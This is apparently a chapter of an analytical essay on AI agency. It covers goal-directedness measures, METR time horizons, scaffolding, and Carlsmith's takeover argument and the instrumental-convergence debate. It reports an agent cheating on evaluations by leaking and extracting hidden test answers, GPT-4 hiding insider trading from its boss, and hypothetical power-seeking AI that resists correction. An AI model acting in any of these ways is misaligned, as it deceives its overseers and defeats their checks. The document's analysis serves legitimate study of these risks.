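A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. A simple one looks for computers with a particular flaw, breaks in, installs a copy and starts again. Nobody approves each infection, and its author may be unable to stop it. It also has considerable affordances, because it can run code on every machine it enters. But it takes the same steps everywhere. If administrators repair the flaw, the worm keeps trying the same attack, and only its author can devise another. The worm by itself therefore fails the causal test, as the thermostat does.

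Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale doesn't fit a system like the worm well, because it was meant for systems that gain independence as they take on more tasks. The worm automates a single task, which suggests level 1, but it works entirely without oversight, which suggests level 5.

A Go program is close to the opposite. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave AlphaGo a 3 for autonomy because it chooses and plays its moves without human oversight during a game, although people start the games and deal with technical problems. Suppose a student uses the same program to study. She enters a position, the program searches possible continuations and displays a move, and she decides whether to play it. The program plans as well as before, but it has no autonomy. Like the assistant's permission to spend money, autonomy depends on how people use the program as much as on the program itself.

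Planning can also be hard to see. Bengio and colleagues distinguish programs that explicitly search a tree of possible moves from neural networks that propose a move at once. They describe the network's learned habits as an implicit form of planning. Both systems might play the same move, but an engineer can limit how far ahead an explicit search looks, while implicit planning has no similar setting.

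On the intentional stance, both programs count as wanting to win, but the causal test distinguishes them. If the rules of Go changed and an engineer updated the search to match, the program with search would choose different moves, although the part that judges positions would still reflect the old rules. The network without search would keep playing as before until someone retrained it.

A language model that answers one question has very little autonomy, because it stops when the answer is complete. Its only affordance is showing text to the user. It may do some planning within the answer, such as deciding what a reader needs to know first. The goal mostly comes from the user, though training also gives the model tendencies of its own, such as favouring answers that people rate highly. It can pass the causal test on a small scale. For example, if the user mentions that the reply will go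 to a program that accepts only numbers, a good model will send only numbers.

A scaffold that runs the same model in a loop gives it tools, lets it continue without a person typing, and lets it react when a step fails. Planning then matters more because the model can carry out the steps in its plan. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect memory to have a similar effect, since a system that forgets everything between sessions can hardly pursue a long-term goal.

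| System | Goal | Planning | Autonomy | Affordances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Only together with its designers | None | High, within one tiny job | Switching a heater |
| Simple worm | Only together with its author | None | Very high | Running code on any machine with the flaw |
| Go program used for study | Winning | Extensive | None | Showing a move |
| Model answering one question | Mostly the user's | Some, within the answer | Very low | Showing text |
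| Same model in a loop | Mostly the user's | Some, across many steps | As much as the user allows | Whatever tools the software provides |

People could reasonably call both the worm and the Go program "narrow agents", but they have little else in common. The worm acts autonomously but does not plan, so a defender can contain it by repairing the flaw or disconnecting the machines, without having to outwit it. The Go program used for study can plan better than any human, but it has no autonomy and does no harm because it can only suggest where to put a stone.

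Bengio and colleagues think people might be able to operate narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, safely if the agents' limited abilities made the risk of losing control small enough. They also suggest restricting such an agent's actions to its own field. This precaution is important because an agent with one narrow skill may still be able to affect many things. For example, an agent that can break into computers can gain access to whatever those computers control.

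### Whether models use the abilities they have

None of these cases reveals how strongly a language model pursues a goal that somebody gives it. Success rates are a poor guide, since a model that fails may lack the skill or may have the skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing how well a model does with how well it could do if it made full use of its abilities. Their measure is

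$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

Each $R$ is an average score over many attempts at the task. $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's score, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the score from acting at random, and $R_{\text{best}}$ is the best score possible for a system with the model's measured abilities. The measure is the model's improvement over random choice, divided by the improvement that its abilities would allow. Its value is 1 for a model that uses its abilities fully and 0 for one that does no better than chance. A value above 1 means that the researchers underestimated the model's abilities.

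In one experiment, models built towers from simulated blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and in the simplest task the model must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It isn't given the heights, but it can measure any block any number of times. Each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height, so a single reading of an 8 cm block is usually within about 0.8 cm of the true height. Averaging 16 readings cuts the typical error to 0.2 cm.

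With four blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest two make one of 17 cm. Suppose that a model can measure accurately enough to find the tallest pair nearly every time, but its towers average only 16 cm. Its score is

$$\frac{16-15}{17-15} = 0.5.$$

Now suppose a clumsier model builds a 16 cm tower, the tallest it can. It scores 1, which makes it twice as goal-directed as the other model, even though their towers are equally good.

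To find out what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested its abilities separately. They asked it to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower task, each time adding errors of that size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average result estimates how well the model would do if it measured as carefully during the full task as it did when it only had to measure.

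Three further tasks tested other kinds of effort. In one, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers as close in height as possible, which required thinking of many arrangements and comparing them. In another, it also had to build the towers, while the software replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

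Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind 30 times on each task and subtask with three, four and five blocks. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short when the task included measuring, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Several models did use their abilities fully when they only had to think of the best arrangement.

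Effort dropped most clearly in measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Models often do worse when they have more text to keep track of, but the researchers checked and found that the larger task's extra length didn't account for the drop.

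Some of these models were skilled but not very goal-directed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others when they also had to choose the arrangement, so their goal-directedness scores were low. Zhu found that skill at agentic work rises along with other skills, but being skilled at such work is different from making full use of one's skills. The two highest-scoring models were also among the newest, so goal-directedness may have been rising as well, though eight models are too few to tell.

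The ranking of models was roughly the same on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Everitt and colleagues compared the score with persistence by asking models to build a tower that collapsed at a certain height. Models with higher scores tended to rebuild more, though the Gemini models didn't fit this pattern. Persistence can be misleading, however, because a model that measures a block 40 times may be determined to get it right or may be stuck repeating the same action, as weaker models sometimes were.

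Encouragement helped Gemini 2.0 Flash a little. It built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when the instructions suggested that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

The measure is accurate only if the small tests draw out a model's full ability. If a model is careless even when it has only one block to measure, the researchers will underestimate what it can do, and its score will be too high. The score could also be too low if a model does every subtask well but fails to see how they fit together, because that would look like a lack of effort. This is unlikely, because in the logs the models nearly always understood the right approach, though some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

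A low score also doesn't mean that a model has no goals. The test measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions, and developers may have trained it to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing brevity effectively. For the same reason, a high score shows that a model is diligent about an assigned task, but not whether it would pursue a goal that nobody gave it.

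Everitt and colleagues tested the eight models in March and April 2025, so all of them are now old, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was old even then. They left out models that reason at length before acting, because those models often invented the simulator's replies instead of waiting for them. Companies now use that kind of model for most agentic work, so the finding that most models hold back may no longer be true.

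*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with "probes", small programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity. The behavioural tests alter the environment in controlled ways and include tasks with several goals, some of which are only implied or are steps towards others. The probes test whether the network contains information relevant to the goal before and after the model reasons. This could help distinguish between two systems that behave alike when only one of them keeps track of a goal. However, a successful probe would not show that the network uses the information to choose what to do.

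## How a question-answering model becomes an agent

The claim that a broadly competent AI will also be an agent can mean that any generally competent system must be an agent, that a general system is easy to turn into an agent, or that developers will turn general systems into agents because agents are useful. ChatGPT-3.5 is a counterexample to the first claim at its own level of breadth, though the claim may still hold for much broader systems. But a short program may be enough to give even a model like ChatGPT-3.5 a good deal of agency.

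### Booking a trip, step by step

Suppose again that a woman wants to get from London to Lisbon by Friday for under £300. A question-answering model can tell her which airlines fly the route and suggest looking at Thursday, but she has to do the searching. To make an agent of the same model, an engineer writes a scaffold, which works like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model her request, with a list of tools (search fares, read a page, pay by card) and the format for calling them.
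2. The model replies with text in that format, proposing a search for Thursday fares.
3. The scaffold recognises the format and runs the search.
4. The scaffold adds the result, a cheapest fare of £340, to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model.
5. The model proposes a search for Wednesday, and the loop repeats until the model announces that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or cost.

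The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to an equation in which an agentic language model is a language model plus a "harness", another word for a scaffold.

The loop most obviously changes what the model can do, because the model's words now cause searches and payments. It adds autonomy, since nobody approves each step unless the engineer includes a confirmation before the payment. It also adds persistence, because the loop continues after the £340 result, where a chat would have stopped. The model's stored knowledge, including its information about Lisbon, stays the same. The model can use the £340 fare only while that result is in its input text.

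Persistence comes partly from the loop, which guarantees the model another turn, and partly from the model, which has to use that turn well. A weak model in the same loop may propose the same failed search again, or report that it has booked a flight when it hasn't.

This is why the claim that agency is easy to add is only partly true. An engineer can write a basic loop in an afternoon, but for years the resulting agents performed poorly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran GPT-4 with tools on software tasks and estimated that it would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes (METR, 2026).

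Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the more recent improvement probably comes from better harnesses and tools such as code interpreters, rather than from the models. METR's data allow a partial check, because METR ran three models on the same tasks in two software systems. GPT-4o's result was 6 minutes in one system and 5 in the other, while OpenAI's later model o3 reached 116 and 119. Results differed about twentyfold between these models and almost not at all between the systems. However, both systems were competent general-purpose loops, and these models are older than the ones Marcus has in mind, so he could still be right about 2026.

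### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Developers improved the models partly through reinforcement learning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits this method for the gains in coding and maths.

A language model first learns by predicting the next word of existing text, and it gets a correction for each word. In reinforcement learning on long tasks, the correction depends on the outcome of the whole task. The developer collects many tasks whose results software can check, such as fixing a faulty program so that it passes a set of tests. The model attempts each task many times inside a scaffold, and the software scores the results. Training then adjusts the network to make the choices from successful attempts more likely and those from failed attempts less likely.

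Suppose a model attempts one hard programming task 100 times. In 80 attempts it submits its first version unchecked, and 8 of these pass. In the other 20 it runs the program, reads the error message and makes repairs, and 10 of these pass. The checked attempts produce 10 of the 18 successes, or 56%, although they are only 20% of all attempts. Rewarding success therefore makes checking more common, even if nobody tells the model to check. Over many tasks, the model can develop habits of retrying, testing its work and looking for other approaches. Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness is meant to detect this kind of effort, and most of the models they tested in early 2025 fell short on it.

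Unlike a scaffold, this training changes the network itself, so the habits can carry over to other scaffolds and to ordinary chat, though they may not be equally strong everywhere. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The resulting agent could be determined when fixing code but mediocre at tasks that don't end in a test.

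The training also rewards the score, which is only a proxy for what the developer wants. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Programmers seldom do such things, so imitation of human text is a poor explanation. The behavior is roughly what one would expect from a system that had learned to pass tests. But the link to training is an inference, and METR believes the prompts in a scaffold can also affect how often a model cheats.

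### Simulating an agent

Before this kind of training became common, several writers argued that a language model isn't an agent, even when its text reads like the work of one. The pseudonymous writer Janus, in the 2022 essay "Simulators", compared the model to a set of physical laws. The model determines how a text continues, and the characters in the text are "simulacra" that it runs. It can write a murderer's lines as well as a detective's without sharing the goals of either. Murray Shanahan and colleagues made a related argument in 2023, describing chatbots as role-playing. On this view, the travel assistant who wants a cheap fare is a character, and the network only predicts what such a character would do next.

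A guessing game makes the view more plausible. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a user who asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". Several questions later, the user asks for the number. An experimenter can make every run identical up to that last question by always picking the model's highest-scoring word, then introduce chance only in the final answer. If the model says 7 in one run and 4 in the next, it can't have settled on either beforehand. It only produced what a player with a number in mind might say.

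Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, applies the same caution to a well-known experiment in which GPT-4, playing an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its fictional boss. The prompt never told it to lie, but did supply the role, the pressure to perform and the tip. He argues that a goal belonging to a character in the prompt isn't necessarily a goal of the model that generates the character's actions.

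Shkolnikov's own experiments, on two families of openly available models, gave mixed results. Some behaviour that looked deceptive had no deceptive mechanism behind it. In other tests, changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly the model favoured a misleading answer. The models were therefore sometimes sensitive to what a lie would achieve, which is a large part of what people mean by deceiving on purpose. Shkolnikov maintains that even this doesn't establish agency, because the strategy may have come from the context or from training. His paper is a single-author preprint. Its standard for agency also seems too strict, because AlphaGo's pursuit of winning came entirely from training, and people get many of their aims from evolution and upbringing.

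A more serious problem with the simulator view is that it describes a pure text predictor, and companies no longer sell many of those. Reinforcement learning selects a network's outputs for their results, whether or not any human author would have written them. After enough of it, the model may no longer be continuing the behaviour of any character in its training text. A defender of the view can reply that the training has only settled which character the model plays. The two descriptions are then hard to tell apart, and under either one, a model that books travel with a card number spends real money.

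The two accounts suggest different predictions. If a goal belongs to a character, a new prompt should get rid of it, but a tendency that training put into the network should show up under many prompts, including some that forbid it. GPT-5.6 Sol used strategies that its tasks disallowed, which is some evidence for a trained tendency. So is Everitt and colleagues' finding that models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness on four different tasks. Either result could still come from a character that a model adopts whenever it sees something resembling a test.

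### What a broad agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, which gives the probability of each possible next state of its environment, given the current state and the agent's action. This might seem to show that broad competence and agency are inseparable.

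The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and always has at least two actions to choose from. A goal is a sequence of at most $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For any such goal, the agent must succeed with probability at least $(1-\delta)p$, where $p$ is the best possible agent's probability of success and $\delta$ is the allowed failure rate. The proof makes no assumptions about how the agent was built or trained.

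The mouse on the ice from the causal test of agency shows roughly how the proof works. When the mouse tries to go right, it slips to the left with probability 0.25. Suppose it could follow instructions, and an experimenter offered it a choice of two goals for its next 100 attempts to go right: slip at most 20 times, or slip more than 20 times. A competent mouse would choose "more than 20", because it should expect about 25 slips. If the dividing line were 30, it would choose "at most 30". By moving the line, the experimenter can find where the mouse changes its choice, at about 25, and so learn that it slips about a quarter of the time. The experimenter learns this from the mouse's choices alone, without looking inside its head or watching it slip.

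Richens and colleagues use choices of this either-or kind to recover every probability in the environment. If $P$ is a true probability and $\hat P$ the recovered one, they show that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an optimal agent with $P = 0.25$, the error is at most about 0.06 when $n = 101$ and about 0.19 when $n = 11$. An agent that can pursue longer goals or that fails less often must therefore have a more accurate model of its world.

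The guarantee does not hold for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act perfectly even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. They also tested a less ideal agent, which failed completely at some goals, in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

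The theorem assumes an agent and proves that it has a predictive model. It doesn't prove that something with a predictive model has goals. A weather forecasting system can contain an excellent model of the atmosphere without having any goals. "General" also has a restricted meaning here, since the agent in the 20-state world would count as general if it could reach enough goals there. The result therefore supports the claim that an agent able to pursue many long-term goals in the real world would have to know a great deal about that world, but not the claim that breadth entails agency.

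The result lends some support to the claim that agency is easy to add. As Richens and colleagues point out, an accurate world model is enough in principle to work out good behaviour for any well-defined objective. Someone who has the model needs only a goal and a planning method, though planning in a world as large as ours could take a great deal of computation. Richens and colleagues also caution that they have shown only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, and that the agent may not use it to plan. Their proof does not cover environments that the agent can only partly observe, which include nearly all real ones, but a later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to them.

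### METR's time horizons

The best-known record of how agents have improved is METR's series of time horizons, which began with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It usually runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, which amounts to

$$\text{chance of success} = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

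where $t$ is the time the person needs and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is $h$, because its chance of success is one half when $t = h$. This is a relative of Burden and Hernández-Orallo's curves, with human time as the scale of difficulty.

The table's estimates for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, where Lee (2026) read them from METR's chart. The Mythos estimate comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder. The others come from METR's January 2026 table.

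| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
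| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The January values are a little too high for recent models. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would fall from 5.3 hours to no less than about 4.3. This change is small compared with the roughly ninetyfold rise since GPT-4.

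The values at the top of the table are much less reliable. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert, so few tasks were hard enough for the strongest models to fail. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

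The estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. In January, METR put the doubling time at about 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. METR says the trend is somewhat sensitive to its choice of tasks.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These results include new tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable with the table.

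The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Skill and autonomy in one number

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long an agent can work alone, according to a January note by one of the original paper's main authors (METR, 2026). Agents usually take a fraction of that time on tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look up less.

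The horizon partly reflects autonomy, because the agent must finish the whole task without a person stepping in. It also depends on the model's knowledge, how rarely it makes mistakes and whether it detects them. The original paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

These causes can lengthen an agent's horizon by the same amount. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of ruining the job at each step. It has an even chance of completing about 34 steps, because $0.98^{34} \approx 0.5$. If the chance of ruin falls to 1%, the horizon roughly doubles, to about 69 steps. A developer could halve the chance of ruin by teaching the model more so that it makes half as many errors, which is an increase in skill. The developer could also train the model to find and repair half of its errors without changing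 how often it makes them, which is closer to goal-directedness.

However, real agents' failures aren't purely random. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had been a coin toss, six attempts at each would have given all successes or all failures on only about 3% of tasks. This suggests that many failures come from something specific the model can't do, though a fixed bad habit, such as always stopping early, would produce the same pattern.

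The horizon doesn't measure breadth either, since nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

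A long horizon also does not show that a model has aims of its own, because METR assigns every task. But it does affect how much harm a model could do if it had such aims, or if it pursued an assigned goal in unauthorised ways, as some agents did in 2026.

### Agents at work

By late 2026, developers were clearly turning general models into agents. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had predicted this on economic grounds years earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how much the company's own researchers had come to rely on agents. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power.

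The agents still could not work reliably without help, though. OpenAI estimates that between March and October their unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

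These results suggest a 50% horizon of a few hours at most on OpenAI's own work, against about a week on METR's tasks. The gap is wider at higher reliability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while he puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's suite at 4 hours. Part of the difference arises because METR times skilled outsiders who are new to the project, and someone who knows the work well may be up to ten times faster. Naam argues that the gap is too large for this to explain fully. His OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. He points to the benchmarks' bias towards clear-cut tasks that software can mark, over the messier work people do in practice.

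## What the argument for AI takeover requires

An agent that can work for days without help is not dangerous merely because it can keep going. The best-known argument for AI takeover also requires it to be very good at certain things, to have an objective that its designers did not intend, and to understand what power would do for that objective. Carlsmith sets out the argument as six premises about what will happen by 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it:

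1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
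5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. He originally gave the first premise a probability of about 65%, which implies about 8% for the other five together (0.65 × 0.08 ≈ 0.05). Most of his doubt was about the later premises. Someone who was certain that engineers would build these systems, but agreed with him about the rest, would still have put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%.

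### Capability, planning and strategic awareness

The advanced capability condition in Carlsmith's definition does not require AGI. A system need only outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together. His list of such tasks includes research, persuasion, strategy, hacking and engineering. Carlsmith deliberately chose a low threshold, and he accepts that some systems above it might not be very threatening. He doubts that any threshold of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

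Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world. AlphaGo does this and a thermostat doesn't. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't do it either, unless it chooses its words to bring about some result. The objective may be short-term, and a system may have one only while working on a task. Carlsmith doesn't require any particular means of acting, so a system that only answers questions could qualify.

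A planner has strategic awareness if its model of the world is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power. It could predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo can't do this because its model covers only the Go board. A language model may have the knowledge, but it has strategic awareness only if it uses that knowledge in its planning.

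The argument requires breadth mainly because it requires strategic awareness. "Some set of tasks" could in principle be a single task, but predicting how people will react to a power grab requires knowing a good deal about people, institutions and machines. Carlsmith thinks it would be hard to keep this knowledge from models that learn from internet text.

| Premise | Properties it relies on | Reason |
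|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | All three | They define the system |
| 2. Incentives | Planning and strategic awareness | People want advanced capability anyway; the question is whether they can get it without a strategic planner |
| 3. Hard to align | Planning and strategic awareness | Only a system with objectives can have the wrong ones and see power as a means to them |
| 4. Harmful power-seeking | All three | The system must see the use of power and be able to gain some |
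| 5. Permanent loss of power | Mainly advanced capability | The systems must overcome people's efforts to correct them |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | None | This is a judgement about what makes the future valuable |

On the second premise, Carlsmith gives most weight to the usefulness of strategic planners, and says it would be a substantial comfort if other systems could do the same work equally well. But a company could end up with a strategic planner by combining several programs. One might propose business plans, another predict their earnings, another judge whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical, and another divide the chosen plan into jobs. Together they would pursue higher earnings for the company, even though no single program would. Applying Carlsmith's three tests therefore requires examining the whole arrangement as well as each model in it.

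### Why power is useful for most goals

The third and fourth premises depend on instrumental convergence, the claim that certain means are useful for almost any goal. Staying in operation, gaining resources and improving its own abilities would help a system whether its goal was to cure a disease or make paper clips. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to prove theorems. Money would help it hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs.

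Carlsmith's evidence from real systems includes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The training rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for spotting them, but the players learned strategies that depended on controlling the blocks and ramps. The hiders even locked up ramps they had no obvious use for, because the seekers could use them to get in. The experiment shows that a system can learn to seize resources without being rewarded for it. It doesn't show that this is hard to prevent, since the trainers weren't trying to discourage it. It's also unclear how much planning the players did.

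The instrumental convergence thesis applies only to systems with goals. A language model may be able to explain in detail how a general seizes a capital, but that ability gives it no reason to seize one. Bales and colleagues point out that the thesis assumes AI systems will have goals, and even then power is of little use for a few goals, such as doing nothing. A commenter on the forum post *Where are the red lines for AI?* imagines an AI that has human abilities in most fields because it learned to imitate people, and that poses no existential threat because it keeps behaving like a human. How safe such an AI would be depends on which people it imitates.

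AlphaGo has the goal of winning at Go, and more computing power would help it win, but its model of the game doesn't represent computers or the people who own them. The simple account of takeover therefore requires general knowledge as well as agency.

A system can also have the wrong goal without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs the electricity grid for two towns and, in certain storms, supplies only one of them. People might die, but engineers could correct the fault because the AI would not work against them. The AI would be far more dangerous if it resisted the engineers, or if it broke into other companies' computers to plan its supply better. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim with possible exceptions. For example, training might produce a system that understands power but never considers seizing it. This strikes him as "a delicate dance",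 though, because the system would have to keep ignoring something it knew would help.

### Whether agents would pursue what is useful

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes the main philosophical objection. He accepts that power would help with a wide range of goals. But it doesn't follow that a wide range of agents would pursue power, and still less that they would pursue it so far that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The argument for takeover requires that last, much stronger claim. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

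Carlsmith had already answered a similar objection, that many people show little interest in power, by arguing that their restraint depends on their circumstances. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because it takes enormous effort and will probably fail, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This answer explains a lack of ambition better than it explains moral restraint, since Thorstad declines to commit the robbery even though he stipulates that it would succeed. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether an AI's objectives would contain anything that restrains it in the same way.

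Thorstad accepts that training can give a system slightly wrong goals. A system that cared a little too much about green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. He argues that takeover requires a drastic error, such as an AI that barely minds disempowering people, and that the known examples of training gone wrong mostly involve very simple systems. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand such instructions better than a fairy-tale genie does, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do during a task.

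Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the normal case. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) that rests on counting options. In a simple version, a robot can shut down for good or enter a room with two places where it could stay. If we assign values at random to these three final states, the best one is in the room two times out of three. Most random goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, and the majority grows with the number of places in the room.

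Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states that the robot can never leave, in which it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, a random goal favours Dreamland ten times out of twelve. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then engineers would have an easy way to make AI safe. The defender could also say that a sensible robot would see the ten dreams as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with that answer, but it means that counting states was a poor guide to what the robot would do. He adds that the theorem describes what happens when someone shuffles an agent's values, whereas a real agent acts on the values it has.

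This is a strong objection, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on the theorem. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more limited claim. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and of chances of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning it picks the option with the best average result by its own values. If one position gives the agent every option that another does and some extra ones, the agent can't do worse in the first position, so power in this sense is useful whatever the agent wants.

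Many positions can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A "veto" lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the veto, which avoids that outcome for certain, while the boost avoids it with probability 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which option gives the agent more power depends on what it wants, so instrumental convergence doesn't predict which one an agent will choose.

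The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, which no such agent would rank below anything else. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to agents with a good shot at absolute or near-absolute power than to agents in a crowded world where reaching for power is risky and closes off other options. A simple inequality shows what is at stake. Let $p$ be the agent's chance of success if it tries to take power. Let $W$ be how good the result is by its own values if it succeeds, $F$ if it tries and fails, and $N$ if it never tries. It does better by trying when

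$$pW + (1-p)F > N.$$

If failure is worth 0 and success is worth 1, the agent should try whenever $p$ is greater than $N$. An agent that expects to achieve 30% of what it wants by cooperating would try at any chance of success above 30%, while one that expects to achieve 95% would need a chance above 95%. Thorstad's point about the bank concerns $W$. If the agent cares about what it would have to do to people, success might be worth only 0.4 to it, and with $N$ at 0.5 it wouldn't try even if it were sure to win. Carlsmith's point about the cheque concerns $p$, which rises with capability. An AI that behaves well while it is weak could therefore become dangerous as it grows more capable, even if its goals stay the same.

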